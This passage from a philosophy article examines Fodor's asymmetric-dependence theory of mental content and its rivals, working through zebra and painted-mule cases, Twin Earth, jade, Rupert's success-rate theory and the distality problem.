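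In one such world, zebras evolved plain brown coats, but the parent's brain still responds to black and white stripes with ZEBRA, so a striped mule causes ZEBRA and a zebra does not. Fodor can answer that a world in which a whole species looks different is further from ours than one in which a visitor notices a mule's ears. That seems right in this case, but the theory gives no measure of nearness, so it relies on us to judge correctly which of two changes is smaller.

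### Pavlov's dog

"Only because" can also refer to history. In Ivan Pavlov's experiments on conditioning, food made a dog salivate, and after the dog had often heard a bell before being fed, the bell did too. The bell has this effect only because food had it first, and food's effect did not depend on the bell. If asymmetric dependence meant that one connection had produced the other, salivation would meet the conditions for meaning food. Salivation may be a sign of food, as smoke is a sign of fire, but it is not a thought about food, so a dog that salivates at a bell has not thought anything false.

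Fodor discussed the case in 1987 and answered that the dependence must be synchronic, meaning that it must hold at one time. If food suddenly stopped making the dog salivate after the training, the bell would still do so, at least for a while. The bell law arose because of the food law but no longer depends on it, so salivation fails the third condition. By contrast, if zebras stopped causing ZEBRA in the parent today, painted mules would stop causing it today too.

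The same requirement deals with unusual ways of learning. Suppose a child acquires ZEBRA entirely from painted mules, at a zoo that has no zebras, and later applies it to zebras in Kenya. The zebra law grew out of the mule law, so if the dependence were historical, ZEBRA would mean painted mule. For Fodor, the meaning depends on how the laws are related now. If the grown child would stop applying ZEBRA to mules on discovering the paint, but would go on applying it to zebras, then ZEBRA means zebra. If the child would do the reverse, Fodor's theory does not support the claim that ZEBRA means zebra. In both cases, the way the child learned ZEBRA matters only because it shaped how the child responds to things now.

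This differs greatly from Dretske's account, in which the learning period fixed the content. *Naturalizing Semantics* (1990), a dissertation on the two philosophers, describes Fodor's relations as synchronic and Dretske's account as genetic, meaning that it concerns how a state acquired its function. Fodor no longer had to say when learning ends, a problem he had raised against Dretske.

### Twin Earth and actual causes

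The second condition, that some Xs actually cause "X"s, brings a little history back into the theory. Fodor added it because of Hilary Putnam's 1975 Twin Earth thought experiment. Twin Earth is exactly like Earth, except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is XYZ, the imaginary look-alike of water that also appeared in Dretske's discussion of learning. Most philosophers agree with Putnam that people on Earth think about H₂O and people on Twin Earth think about XYZ, even if neither group knows any chemistry.

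A theory based only on what *would* cause a state has trouble distinguishing H₂O from XYZ. No XYZ has ever caused WATER in anyone on Earth, but it would if there were any. If H₂O did not cause WATER, XYZ would not cause it either, because it affects people in the same way. For the same reason, if XYZ did not cause WATER, H₂O would not. The two laws depend on each other, so neither liquid meets the condition of asymmetric dependence.

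The word "actually" in the second and third conditions solves the problem. The second condition requires that what a state means has actually caused it, so WATER on Earth cannot mean XYZ, which has never caused it there. The third condition applies only to things that actually cause the state, so XYZ cannot prevent WATER on Earth from meaning H₂O. On Twin Earth, the same conditions make WATER mean XYZ.

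Fodor also has to say that samples of H₂O on Earth cause WATER *qua* (as) H₂O, and not *qua* H₂O-or-XYZ. Every sample of H₂O is also a sample of H₂O-or-XYZ, so one could otherwise say that H₂O-or-XYZ actually causes WATER on Earth. The disjunctive law and the H₂O law would then depend on each other, and the third condition would fail.

The new condition supports the claim that WATER means H₂O only as long as XYZ does not actually cause WATER. If a tanker of XYZ reached Earth and people drank from it, XYZ would cause WATER, and the two laws would still depend on each other, so the theory would no longer support that claim. Painted mules do not create this difficulty, because people can tell them from zebras. Stine's zoo visitor could try paint remover, for example, so the mule law can fail while the zebra law holds.

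The restriction to actual causes is slightly at odds with Fodor's criticism of Dretske. He had objected that a painted mule *would* have caused ZEBRA during the lessons, even if none was there, yet in 1990 he ignored XYZ because none was there. He could reply that he still relied on what would happen when comparing the laws, and used actual history only to decide which laws to compare. In *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), however, he gave up the historical part of the theory, arguing that cases like XYZ are impossible given the laws of nature, so a theory of content does not have to cover them.

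### Why smoke does not mean fire

Suppose only fire causes smoke. Then there is a law that fire causes smoke, and fires actually cause it. The third condition is also met, because it applies only to other causes and smoke has none. Without a further condition, smoke would mean fire in the same sense that ZEBRA means zebra, and any other effect with only one kind of cause would mean that cause. Fodor wanted to avoid the view that everything means something, which he called "pansemanticism".

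The fourth condition requires robustness, meaning that things the state is not about must sometimes cause it. Mariano quotes Fodor as saying that "asymmetric dependence engenders content only if it produces robustness". A state that only zebras could ever cause would detect zebras perfectly, but it would not qualify as a representation under these conditions. Misrepresentation is a problem for most other theories, whereas this one requires a representation to have some causes of the wrong kind.

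The fourth condition works if it requires some tokenings to occur without an X among their causes. Read literally, the conditions imply that smoke means fire. A match, which is not a fire, can cause smoke, but only because fire causes smoke, and fire can do so without matches. The stricter reading excludes this case because the match causes smoke by causing a fire. ZEBRA still passes, since a painted mule can cause it without any zebra being present.

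### Questions about zebras

The theory can treat other look-alikes like painted mules. A stuffed zebra, or a pale horse behind a fence at dusk, causes ZEBRA because it looks like a zebra and zebras with that look cause ZEBRA. The theorist does not have to classify dusk as abnormal or list the distances from which one can recognise a zebra, so the theory avoids the circularity that threatened accounts based on optimal conditions.

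The question about striped African animals, which optimal conditions failed to exclude, is a better test. On Fodor's theory, the question causes ZEBRA only because zebras cause ZEBRA. If zebras caused some other state in the listener, the question would presumably cause that state too. But zebras could still cause ZEBRA in someone who had never heard the question or didn't know English.

The listener's beliefs play a part in this, because someone who did not know that zebras have stripes could not answer the question. Fodor can allow that beliefs may form part of the mechanism that connects the question with ZEBRA, but in his theory only the relation between the laws determines what ZEBRA means. Two people may therefore use quite different beliefs to answer the question and still think of the same animal.

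The theory has more trouble with a microelectrode in the brain or the image on the retina, since either could apparently cause ZEBRA even if there were no law that zebras cause ZEBRA.

### Unicorns

Fodor's theory can apply to UNICORN even though there are no unicorns to cause it, because his laws connect properties, and a law can hold of a property that nothing has. A theory that starts from the individuals that cause a representation seems unable to explain UNICORN. It may be true that a unicorn would cause UNICORN if there were one. Pictures of unicorns also cause it, as would a white pony with a horn glued to its forehead. If they do so only because a unicorn would, then UNICORN means unicorn.

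The direction of the dependence is harder to establish for unicorns than for zebras. Pictures, stories and talk cause every actual tokening of UNICORN, while the law that unicorns cause UNICORN has never had an instance. Fodor would have to say that the pictures cause UNICORN because they look like unicorns, but one might suspect that a unicorn would cause it only because it would look like the pictures.

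No unicorn has actually caused UNICORN, so the symbol fails the second condition, which Fodor introduced to handle the water case. Fodor could drop that condition, as he later did, but then he needs another answer to Twin Earth. He could instead treat UNICORN as a complex symbol, built from HORSE and HORN, to which the conditions do not directly apply. That would work for unicorns, but it requires every symbol for something that doesn't exist to have suitable parts.

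Failing the conditions does not show that UNICORN is meaningless, however, because Fodor put them forward only as sufficient for meaning.

### A sufficient condition

In 1984 Fodor asked for a theory that says R represents S "if and only if" some naturalistic condition holds. In 1990 he claimed only the "if". Any symbol that meets his conditions has the content they specify, but a symbol that does not meet them might have content for another reason. A meaningful state that fails one of the conditions is therefore not a counterexample. To refute the theory, a critic has to describe a state that meets all the conditions but does not mean what they imply.

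Fodor thought that even the weaker claim would be important, because it would show that a purely physical thing could have content. But the theory would be of little use to psychology if hardly any human thought met its conditions. *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* presses this point, arguing that Fodor cannot consider only hypothetical cases in which his conditions hold, and must ask whether the laws that govern an actual thinker's symbols depend on one another in the way he describes.

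Fodor's conditions do not refer to what a state is for or how natural selection produced it. In a thought experiment adapted from Donald Davidson, lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create an exact physical copy of the parent at the zoo. The copy has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so theories based on selection or learning imply that none of its states has content yet. But its brain would respond to zebras and painted mules exactly as the parent's does, so the same laws would depend on one another in the same way. The copy's ZEBRA would therefore meet Fodor's conditions for meaning zebra once a zebra and something else had each caused it, or immediately if the second and fourth conditions were dropped.

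The theory also leaves out inference. Fodor rejected every version of the view, held by many philosophers, that what a concept means depends on the conclusions a person draws with it, such as that zebras are mammals. He defended what he called informational atomism, on which the concepts that single words express have no parts, and each gets its content from its own relations to things in the world. In principle, someone could have ZEBRA without MAMMAL or STRIPE.

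Jacob (2020), in *Coping with informational atomism*, gives two reasons for Fodor's hostility to holism, the view that the content of any one belief depends on all the others. A zoologist and a four-year-old believe very different things about zebras. If these differences changed the content of the concept ZEBRA, the two might never share a thought about zebras, and psychological laws could hardly predict what people who think of zebras will do. Fodor also believed holism leads to relativism, which he detested. Asymmetric dependence was meant to let the zoologist and the child think about the same animals, since in both, painted mules cause ZEBRA only because zebras do.

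## What are the strongest objections to asymmetric dependence?

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa attacked Fodor's conditions in a series of papers. In *“X” Means X* (1992), they argued that even the revised conditions of 1990 fail. Aizawa summarised their case in *Lloyd’s Dialectical Theory of Representation* (1994). He said the conditions are too strong, because some human brain states that have content don't meet them, and too weak, because some meaningless objects do. Adams and Aizawa also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal theories, so its summaries of their objections are their own.

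### Electrodes and drugs

Suppose ZEBRA is the firing of certain neurons, and a surgeon makes them fire with current from a microelectrode. The current would have this effect whether or not zebras did. Fodor's third condition requires the law connecting the current with ZEBRA to depend on the law connecting zebras with ZEBRA, so this case violates it. A hallucinogen might also trigger the neurons directly. Adams and Aizawa concluded that if such means can produce almost any brain event, almost no mental representation meets the condition.

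Fodor can reply that the third condition covers only things that "actually" cause ZEBRA, and most people have never had an electrode in their brains. But suppose a surgeon has stimulated these neurons once in a patient. Fodor's conditions no longer support the claim that the patient's ZEBRA means zebra, although the patient recognises zebras and mistakes painted mules for them exactly as before the operation. Since his conditions are only sufficient, Fodor could consistently say that the patient's ZEBRA now has its content for some other reason, but it's hard to believe that one pulse of current changed what gives the thought its content. Random firing is a more serious problem because it may happen in anyone, without surgery.

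A defender could also deny that ZEBRA is just the firing of these neurons, and say that the firing counts as ZEBRA only in a brain where zebras can cause it. The electrode law would then depend on the zebra law. But this makes the connection with zebras part of the definition of ZEBRA, so that connection is no longer a causal law that might have failed to hold. If the defender instead defines ZEBRA by its effects on speech and other thoughts, an electrode can again produce it whether or not zebras can.

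Stampe's theory can handle this case because a brain with an electrode in it is not in optimal conditions. Fodor cannot exclude it this way because he gave up the distinction between good and bad conditions. The objection makes it doubtful that Fodor's conditions for meaning explain the content of human thoughts in general, though it doesn't refute the claim that they are sufficient.

### Jade

Jadeite and nephrite are different minerals, but both are called jade. Before anyone could distinguish them chemically, either mineral would have caused the state JADE in a gem dealer.

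On Fodor's conditions, JADE can mean neither jadeite nor nephrite. The dealer can't tell them apart, so if either mineral stopped causing JADE, the other would too. The laws linking the two minerals to JADE therefore depend on each other, and the dependence is not asymmetric. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that JADE also cannot mean jade, the category that includes both minerals, because the law that jade causes JADE and the laws about the two minerals depend on each other.

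Fodor's answers to the Twin Earth case do not work for jade. He first said that XYZ never actually caused WATER on Earth, and later that XYZ was impossible given the laws of nature. But jadeite and nephrite both exist, and both had caused JADE in the dealer.

Perhaps the dealer could have learned a test for telling the minerals apart, just as a zoo visitor can learn to look at a mule's ears. If the dealer had then kept JADE for jadeite, the nephrite law would have failed and the jadeite law would have survived. But the dealer could just as well have kept JADE for nephrite. Nothing in the dealer's present responses makes either outcome more likely, so neither law depends asymmetrically on the other.

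The claim that JADE means jade is easier to defend, because the encyclopedia's argument against it also seems to imply, wrongly, that ZEBRA doesn't mean zebra. Many zoo visitors can't tell plains zebras from mountain zebras. If plains zebras stopped causing ZEBRA in such a visitor, mountain zebras would stop too, and so would zebras in general. Fodor can reply that a plains zebra causes ZEBRA *qua* zebra and not *qua* plains zebra, so there is no separate law about plains zebras to which the third condition would apply.

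He could say that both minerals likewise cause JADE *qua* jade. This is less convincing, because jadeite and nephrite differ chemically and share mainly their look and feel. A law that covers both would seem to be about that appearance, so it would also cover a good glass imitation. The objection is therefore strongest against concepts like JADE, whose instances share an appearance but not an underlying nature.

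### Does the dependence rest on meaning?

According to Fodor, painted mules cause ZEBRA only because zebras do. The encyclopedia lists Seager, Wallis and Gibson, along with Adams and Aizawa, among the philosophers who have objected that this dependence needs an explanation. ZEBRA is presumably a set of chemical events in the brain, and one would expect many things to be able to produce such events independently of one another. The obvious explanation is that ZEBRA means zebra and someone mistakes the painted mule for a zebra. But Fodor meant the dependence to explain why ZEBRA means zebra, so this explanation would make his theory circular.

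Even sympathetic statements of the theory can presuppose meaning. Uslu, for example, describes Fodor as requiring an "independent semantic relation" between a thing and the state that represents it. A lecture in the Gifford Archives makes a more specific criticism. Fodor's theory implies that if cats did not cause people to say "cat", pictures of cats would not do so either. To assess this, we have to imagine how cats might fail to cause "cat". On the lecture's reading, Fodor thinks this would most likely happen because the word did not refer to cats. If he relies on this, he is using reference to decide which imaginary situations are relevant, even though his theory is supposed to explain reference.

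Fodor could reply that his theory requires the dependence to exist but does not have to explain it. In a passage from *Psychosemantics* that Rupert quotes, Fodor says that the reliable correlation between mind and world matters, not the mechanism behind it. We may use our knowledge of what ZEBRA means to discover that mules cause ZEBRA only because zebras do, but it does not follow that this dependence consists in that meaning.

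This reply is fair if someone can describe the dependence without mentioning what ZEBRA means. Part of the description is easy, because zebras and painted mules both affect the visitor through their stripes and horse-like shape. If the visitor's brain stopped responding to these features with ZEBRA, both laws would fail.

It is harder to explain why the mule law can fail while the zebra law survives. A defender could point out that if paint came off on the visitor's hand, the mule would stop causing ZEBRA, while touching a real zebra would not have this effect. An observer could discover this fact about the visitor's responses without knowing what ZEBRA means.

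The defender still has to exclude the world in which zebras evolved brown coats and the law connecting mules to ZEBRA holds without the law connecting zebras to ZEBRA. If the only reason for calling that world remote is that ZEBRA would apply to the wrong animals there, the account again presupposes the meaning it is supposed to explain. The critics have not shown that every explanation of the dependence must appeal to meaning, but Fodor needs a way to rank possible situations by closeness without doing so, and "other things equal" does not provide one.

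### Do the laws depend on each other at all?

The circularity objection is about what explains the dependence, but in *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight*, the philosopher Mark Greenberg denies that the laws depend on one another in the way Fodor's theory requires. Each law operates through some mechanism in the thinker, and these mechanisms overlap only in part. Greenberg argues that the law that is supposed to fix the content generally uses some part that the other laws do not. Removing that part would eliminate this law but not the others, so they do not depend on it.

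Suppose a visitor recognises zebras only by sight. The question "Which African animal has black and white stripes?" also causes ZEBRA in the visitor, through hearing and a knowledge of English. If the visitor went blind, zebras would no longer cause ZEBRA but the question still would, so in this case the question's link to ZEBRA does not depend on the zebras' link. Fodor's account of such questions seemed plausible because we imagined a different change, in which zebras came to cause another state and the question then came to cause that state too.

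Fodor might object that blindness is too large a change. But he replied to Block that we should break the zebra law and leave everything else as it is. Greenberg's proposal seems to do this, since it removes only what the other laws do not use. Imagining that zebras and questions both come to cause a new state requires changing two connections.

A better reply is that blindness does not eliminate the zebra law. Psychological laws hold only if other things are equal, so a blind visitor may be an exception to the law, like a visitor in the dark. Greenberg notes that Fodor's laws are about an individual thinker's symbols, so the defender can't appeal to the fact that zebras still cause ZEBRA in other people. The defender would have to say that the law still holds for the blind visitor, because zebras would cause ZEBRA if the visitor's sight returned. But a law that holds despite blindness might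 hold despite almost anything, and Fodor's test requires us to imagine the law failing. Fodor would need to say which changes eliminate the law and which only interfere with it.

The number of our concepts this objection affects depends partly on how the brain works. A painted mule may cause thoughts about zebras through almost the same visual mechanism as a zebra does, and then there may be no separate part to remove. Questions, photographs and other people's talk are more likely to work through different mechanisms. These are ordinary causes of thought, so the objection is more troubling for Fodor than the one about electrodes.

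Greenberg (2010), in *Thoughts Without Masters*, attributes the difficulties to an assumption that most leading theories of content share, which he calls the achievement view. On this view, to have a thought that involves a certain concept is roughly to be disposed to meet some condition, such as sorting objects correctly or making certain inferences. He proposes that the thinker is instead responsible to a standard, which the thinker may be unable to meet. A parent who could never tell a painted mule from a zebra might still be wrong to think "zebra" in front of the mule. This allows for our imperfect grasp of our concepts, but a naturalist would still have to explain, without mentioning meaning, what makes the parent responsible to one standard and not another.

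### States that are always wrong

Angela Mendelovici's 2013 objection applies to causal theories in general. She argues that a state could misrepresent things in the same way every time it occurs. Colour experience may be an example. Some philosophers hold that nothing in the world is coloured, although surfaces reflect light in different ways and so cause experiences of colour. If they are right, the state RED occurs reliably in response to certain surfaces but is never correct. Mendelovici's own argument is about tracking, a broader relation than causation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes.

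Fodor could treat RED like UNICORN and say that red things would cause RED if there were any. But then the direction of the dependence would be as hard to establish as it was for unicorns, and RED would fail the requirement that a state has actually been caused by what it represents.

Fodor could say instead that RED fails his conditions and gets its content in some other way. But RED may meet them. A certain way of reflecting light reliably causes RED, and dreams or talk of red things might cause RED only because that way of reflecting light does. Fodor's theory would then imply that RED means this way of reflecting light. Philosophers who deny that there are colours would say that RED means something else, so for them it would be a counterexample to Fodor's claim that his conditions are sufficient for meaning.

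A defender can say that colours are real and identify them with ways of reflecting light, which would make most experiences of red correct. Mendelovici objects that a theory of content should not commit us to the existence of colours. That general principle seems right, but it does not show that RED has the content her argument requires.

Mendelovici's other example does not depend on whether colours exist. Suppose a state means that an object is intrinsically heavy, that is, heavy regardless of where it is. No object has this property, but on earth the same objects reliably cause the state. The state explains why someone might reasonably but wrongly infer that a rock that is hard to lift on earth would also be hard to lift on the moon. She argues that causal theories should not rule out such explanations.

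The state could instead mean only that the rock is heavy here, and the person could infer that it is heavy elsewhere from a false belief that an object's weight is the same everywhere. In that case the belief is mistaken, but the state that the rock causes is correct. Mendelovici's examples therefore refute Fodor only if we already accept her account of what the states mean. Marc Artiga has defended theories based on biological function against her examples, and she replied to him in 2016.

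### Counting causes

Rupert proposed the Best Test Theory, a causal theory that does not need laws to depend on one another. On this theory, certain mental symbols refer to whichever natural kind is most efficient at causing them. Natural kinds are categories that are useful in sciences such as chemistry and biology, for example gold or, more controversially, an animal species.

The theory measures efficiency by a success rate. For a kind K and a state *t*:

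> success rate of K for *t* = (occasions on which Ks caused *t*) ÷ (occasions on which Ks caused any mental symbol at all)

A zebra that causes both ZEBRA and ANIMAL counts as one success for ZEBRA, and the ANIMAL thought does not lower the success rate. Zebras that cause no thoughts do not count. Horses may cause only a small share of Rupert's HORSE thoughts, but he put their success rate at probably above 99 per cent, because when a horse makes him think of anything, he almost always thinks "horse".

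The most frequent cause of a state can therefore differ from its most efficient cause. Suppose a child lives near a zoo that often passes off painted mules as zebras, and that the child has had the following encounters:

| Kind of animal | Occasions on which it caused any symbol | Occasions on which it caused ZEBRA | Share of the 60 ZEBRAs | Success rate for ZEBRA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mule | 200 | 40 | 67% | 20% |
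| Zebra | 20 | 18 | 30% | 90% |
| Horse | 100 | 2 | 3% | 2% |

The child saw 200 mules and 20 zebras. Forty painted mules caused the symbol ZEBRA, and the other 160 mules caused other symbols. Zebras caused ZEBRA on 18 of 20 occasions. Mules therefore caused most of the child's ZEBRA tokens, but only because the child saw so many mules. Zebras caused ZEBRA 90% of the time and mules only 20%, so ZEBRA refers to zebras, and the child was wrong about the 40 painted mules.

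On Dan Lloyd's theory, which Aizawa discusses, the measure is reversed, and a representation is about the event that is most probable given that the representation has occurred. The theory has other requirements, but on this measure alone the child's ZEBRA would instead be about a mule, since two thirds of the ZEBRAs came from mules.

The example also shows why Rupert had to limit the comparison to natural kinds. All 40 painted mules caused ZEBRA, a success rate of 100 per cent, and zebras and painted mules together caused it 58 times out of 60, or about 97 per cent. Both rates are higher than that of zebras, so without the restriction the disjunction problem would return. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes suggest that the restriction may be unnecessary, because adding a less efficient kind to a more efficient one lowers the combined rate. That reasoning works for zebras and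 mules in general, whose combined rate is 58 out of 220, or about 26 per cent, but not for zebras and painted mules.

Rupert made this restriction partly because he saw the naturalist's task as explaining how mental symbols relate to the kinds that the sciences already recognise, and no science recognises a kind made up of horses and of cows on dark nights. We can describe such a collection without mentioning meaning, but that does not make it a natural kind. He compared it to the collection of all solid objects that have ever shattered a car's windshield. He also argued that psychology explains more if it assumes that each symbol for a natural kind refers to a single kind.

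### What Rupert's theory gains and loses

The Best Test Theory answers several of the objections to Fodor. An electrode that nobody has used has no success rate, and electrodes are not a natural kind. LSD probably is a natural kind, but it seems to affect the brain too diffusely to have a high success rate for any particular symbol. Rupert made a similar point about the heart. We could not think without a beating heart, but it contributes equally to all our thoughts, so its success rate for OBJECT is very low.

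Rupert's theory also accounts for jade. It allows a symbol to refer to two kinds if their success rates are roughly equal and well above all the others, so the gem dealer's JADE would refer to both jadeite and nephrite. Because the theory counts actual causes, it does not require explaining why one law depends on another or ranking imaginary situations. The charge of circularity and Greenberg's argument about mechanisms therefore do not apply.

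Success rates based on only a few encounters could give the wrong result. Suppose the child sees a single okapi, an African relative of the giraffe with striped legs, and takes it for a zebra. Okapis would then have a success rate of 100 per cent for ZEBRA, compared with 90 per cent for zebras. Rupert suggested that the difference between rates should be statistically significant, which one okapi is not enough to show. But the same standard might leave the child's earliest thoughts about zebras without a definite object, since the child would not yet have seen enough zebras either.

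Questions are harder to exclude as referents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a child who reliably thinks of pigs when asked "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" but often fails to recognise actual pigs. If the question is an instance of a linguistic natural kind, it could have a higher success rate than pigs, and the child's PIG would then refer to the question. Asymmetric dependence gave a more plausible account of this case, at least before Greenberg's objection.

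The theory does not help with symbols for things that do not exist. Unicorns have never caused any thought, so their success rate is zero by stipulation. If there are no colours, the most efficient cause of RED will be something other than redness, so the theory does not weaken Mendelovici's objection. The theory also makes content depend on a person's history. If lightning created a copy of the parent in a swamp, the copy would have no success rates, though Rupert left open whether possible causes, as well as actual ones, should sometimes count.

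The greatest drawback of Rupert's principle is its narrow scope. Fodor meant his theory to cover simple mental symbols in general, except logical ones such as AND, which he thought could be defined by their function alone. Rupert's principle covers only simple symbols for natural kinds, and only while the thinker has no intention about what they refer to. It probably does not apply to an adult's ZEBRA, or even to many uses of HORSE. Rupert's own example of a symbol it might cover was an infant's OBJECT. He expected children to use a few such symbols to fix the reference of others, but this would require further principles.

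Rupert later proposed, in *Representation and Mental Representation*, that a theory of content should help cognitive science explain intelligent behaviour and need not agree with our everyday judgments about what people are thinking of. By this standard, a surprising content for JADE or PIG is not a decisive objection to a theory. It matters more to Fodor, who wanted to vindicate everyday explanations in terms of beliefs and desires. But the child's PIG may be a problem even by Rupert's standard, because if PIG referred to a question, it would be hard to explain why a child who wants to see a pig goes to the sty.

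## Why would a state represent the distant object and not the stimulus?

Whenever a visitor recognises a zebra by sight, a pattern of light falls on the visitor's retina. This pattern is the proximal stimulus, the last outside event before the nervous system responds. The distality problem is to explain why ZEBRA represents the distant animal and not the stimulus, which comes later in the causal chain and is at least as reliable a cause. Fodor's way of sorting causes seems to favour the stimulus.

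### One pattern on the retina

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives the difficulty from a deliberately simple case. Suppose zebras can cause ZEBRA only by way of a single pattern of light on the retina, P. There are then three laws:

1. Zebras cause P.
2. P causes ZEBRA.
3. Zebras cause ZEBRA.

The third law, that zebras cause ZEBRA, holds only because the other two do. If the visitor's brain stopped responding to P, zebras would stop causing ZEBRA. If zebras had brown coats, they would no longer produce P or cause ZEBRA, but P would still cause ZEBRA whenever something else produced it. So the third law depends on the law that P causes ZEBRA, but not the reverse. The dependence also holds at a single time, as Fodor requires. By the same reasoning used to conclude that ZEBRA means zebras and not painted mules, ZEBRA should mean P. The parent looking at a painted mule would then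 not be mistaken, because the mule also produces P.

Even if a world with brown zebras is remote from ours, Fodor can reverse the dependence only if there is a nearer world in which zebras cause ZEBRA and P does not. As long as zebras cause ZEBRA only through P, such a world would need a new connection between zebras and ZEBRA.

Fodor's robustness condition rules out P as the meaning of ZEBRA, but it doesn't make ZEBRA mean zebra. On a strict reading, ZEBRA can mean P only if some tokenings of ZEBRA occur without P among their causes, and in this case none do. But for ZEBRA to mean zebra, Fodor also requires that anything else that causes ZEBRA does so only because zebras do, and P doesn't meet that requirement. So in the simple case, his conditions give ZEBRA no content.

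### Sights, sounds and smells

The connection between zebras and ZEBRA does not depend on any one pattern of stimulation. A zoo visitor may recognise a zebra from the side, from the front or half hidden in long grass, and a keeper may recognise one by its bark or smell. Each of these stimuli has its own connection with ZEBRA.

If the side view stopped causing ZEBRA, zebras would still cause it through the front view and the bark. The law that zebras cause ZEBRA therefore doesn't depend on any one stimulus law. But the stimulus laws don't seem to depend on it either. If zebras came to look, sound and smell different, they would no longer cause ZEBRA, but the old sights, sounds and smells still would. The stimulus laws also don't depend on one another, since a keeper who went deaf could still recognise a zebra by sight.

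A critic could combine the stimuli into one disjunction, such as "side view or front view or bark or smell, and so on". Zebras wouldn't cause ZEBRA if nothing on the list did, but the stimuli on the list could still cause it if zebras no longer produced them. The disjunction would then be basic in the way that P was.

Fodor replied in 1990 that no fixed, finite set of stimuli links zebras to ZEBRA, because almost anything can become evidence of a zebra to someone who knows enough. A tracker may recognise one from its droppings, a laboratory may identify one from a hair, and someone may later invent another method. Since new stimuli can always be added, Fodor argued, no law connects a fixed set of stimuli with ZEBRA, and so no stimulus law is basic.

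Adams and Aizawa (1997), in *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*, challenge Fodor's reasons for denying that symbols mean proximal stimuli. Their Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives a rejoinder that seems to me hard to avoid. Showing that the stimulus laws are not basic doesn't show that the zebra law is, since perhaps no law is basic. Fodor's third condition requires each stimulus that actually causes ZEBRA to do so because zebras do, and having an open-ended list of stimuli doesn't make them any more dependent on zebras.

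A defender might say that the side view causes ZEBRA only because it is a sign of zebras. If zebras stopped looking like that, the visitor would eventually stop responding to it. But an eventual stop is not enough for Fodor. He denied that salivation means food partly because Pavlov's bell would still make the dog salivate for a while after food had stopped doing so. Similarly, the visitor would still respond to the old side view for a while after zebras had stopped looking like that.

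The defender can instead suppose that the zebra law fails as it did in the earlier comparison of zebras and painted mules, where the sight of a zebra produced the state that antelopes actually produce. If every other stimulus from a zebra also produced that state, the stimulus laws would fail along with the zebra law. Fodor needs this change to be smaller than one in which zebras look, sound and smell different, but both changes are large and he has no measure for comparing them.

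### Why correlation favours the stimulus

The problem also affects theories that measure how strongly a state is correlated with its causes. Martinez points to a result in information theory called the data-processing inequality. If zebras can affect ZEBRA only through the stimulus, then

> I(zebra; ZEBRA) ≤ I(stimulus; ZEBRA)

Here I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. "Stimulus" covers everything that reaches the senses, so the result holds however many patterns there are. Each step in a chain can lose information about the zebra, and no later step can restore it. A theory on which a state represents whatever it shares the most information with therefore gives no reason to choose the zebra over the stimulus. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, argue that the newer informational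 theories in cognitive science also attribute content at the wrong distance.

Rupert's appeal to success rates has the same problem. If every zebra that causes ZEBRA does so through a sensory pattern, zebras can hardly be more efficient at causing it than the patterns are. His theory excludes the patterns only because they are not natural kinds.

### Neander's means and ends

A theory based on biological function can distinguish what a system is supposed to detect from how it detects it. Neander used this distinction to answer the distality problem. As Martinez explains it, a perceptual state refers to the distant thing if it has the function of responding to that thing *by* responding to the stimulus, but not of responding to the stimulus by responding to the distant thing. For example, eyes respond to animals by responding to light, not the other way around.

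Neander's principle is better than correlation because it gives a reason to look beyond the nearest cause, but it may pick out a cause that is too distant. Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* describes a thought experiment by Peter Schulte about an insect that turns red when it eats potassium. Toads need potassium, so they evolved to snap at red insects. They therefore respond to potassium by responding to red, and Neander's principle seems to imply that the toad's state represents potassium. But Neander wanted perceptual states to represent visible features. She could reply that the principle only chooses between candidates that the rest of her theory has already accepted, but according to Schulte, potassium is one of those candidates.

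Garson regards this as a separate problem. Even if we agree that the toad's state is about the insect, we can still ask which of the insect's properties it represents. But both questions matter for the parent at the zoo. If a perceptual state represents only stripes and a horse-like shape, it is correct when the parent looks at a painted mule. Neander limited her theory to perception, so another theory must explain the content of the thought that the animal is a zebra.

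Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, argues that Neander's theory doesn't solve the distality problem, and proposes a different version. Schulte's version, Garson explains, relies on perceptual constancy. As a zebra walks away, its image on the retina shrinks, but the zebra doesn't seem to shrink. The visual system produces the same representation of size from many different images, and the common factor behind those images is the animal's size.

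One could still say that the state represents this image or that image or another. Schulte excludes such contents with a rule favoring the least disjunctive cause. Garson finds the rule plausible but ad hoc, and prefers Dretske's answer for organisms that can learn new signals, which is that the list of stimuli keeps changing while the distant thing stays the same.

That looks much like Fodor's open list, but Garson appeals to functions, which Fodor's theory does not have. According to Garson, the mechanism's function is to respond to whatever stimuli learning has recruited, never to the particular stimuli on today's list, so even today the state does not represent that list. Because Fodor also requires the dependence between laws to hold at one time, he would have to say that a person is already disposed to respond to an unlimited variety of signs of zebras, including signs the person has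 not yet learned to use.

Constancy may not be enough even for vision. In *Constancy and Colour Chemistry*, Balthazar argues that Schulte's theory still fails to give visual experiences definite, distant contents because of the way light and surfaces together stimulate the eye.

### The first zebra

Jesse Prinz proposed a theory that combines lawful connections with history. As Artiga (2012) explains in *Prinz's Theory of Conceptual Content*, a concept refers to zebras if zebras would cause it in all nearby possible worlds where the person has the concept, and if a zebra was its first, or "incipient", cause.

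The requirement of a first cause helps with Twin Earth, since H₂O, not XYZ, gave people on Earth their concept of water. But it doesn't explain why a concept represents the distant object rather than the stimulus. When a zebra first caused ZEBRA in a child, it did so through an image on the child's retina, so the image was also a cause.

Prinz expected the other condition to exclude retinal images. Artiga objects that these images also cause the concept in all the nearby worlds where zebras do. Prinz also proposed testing whether the thing would still cause the concept if its appearance changed. If it would, the concept refers to a kind of thing, and if not, it refers to things that look a certain way. This test distinguishes an animal from its appearance, but Artiga thinks it reverses the explanation, because a zebra that looked different would still cause ZEBRA only if ZEBRA already meant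 zebra.

Another problem for the appeal to first causes, Artiga argues, is that meaning can change gradually, with no point at which a new concept replaces the old one. In Artiga's example, a caiman happens to be the first cause of a concept that someone then applies to crocodiles for a lifetime. On Prinz's theory, the person has been wrong about crocodiles all along, unless a new concept replaced the old one at some point.

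### Elms, beeches and a botanist

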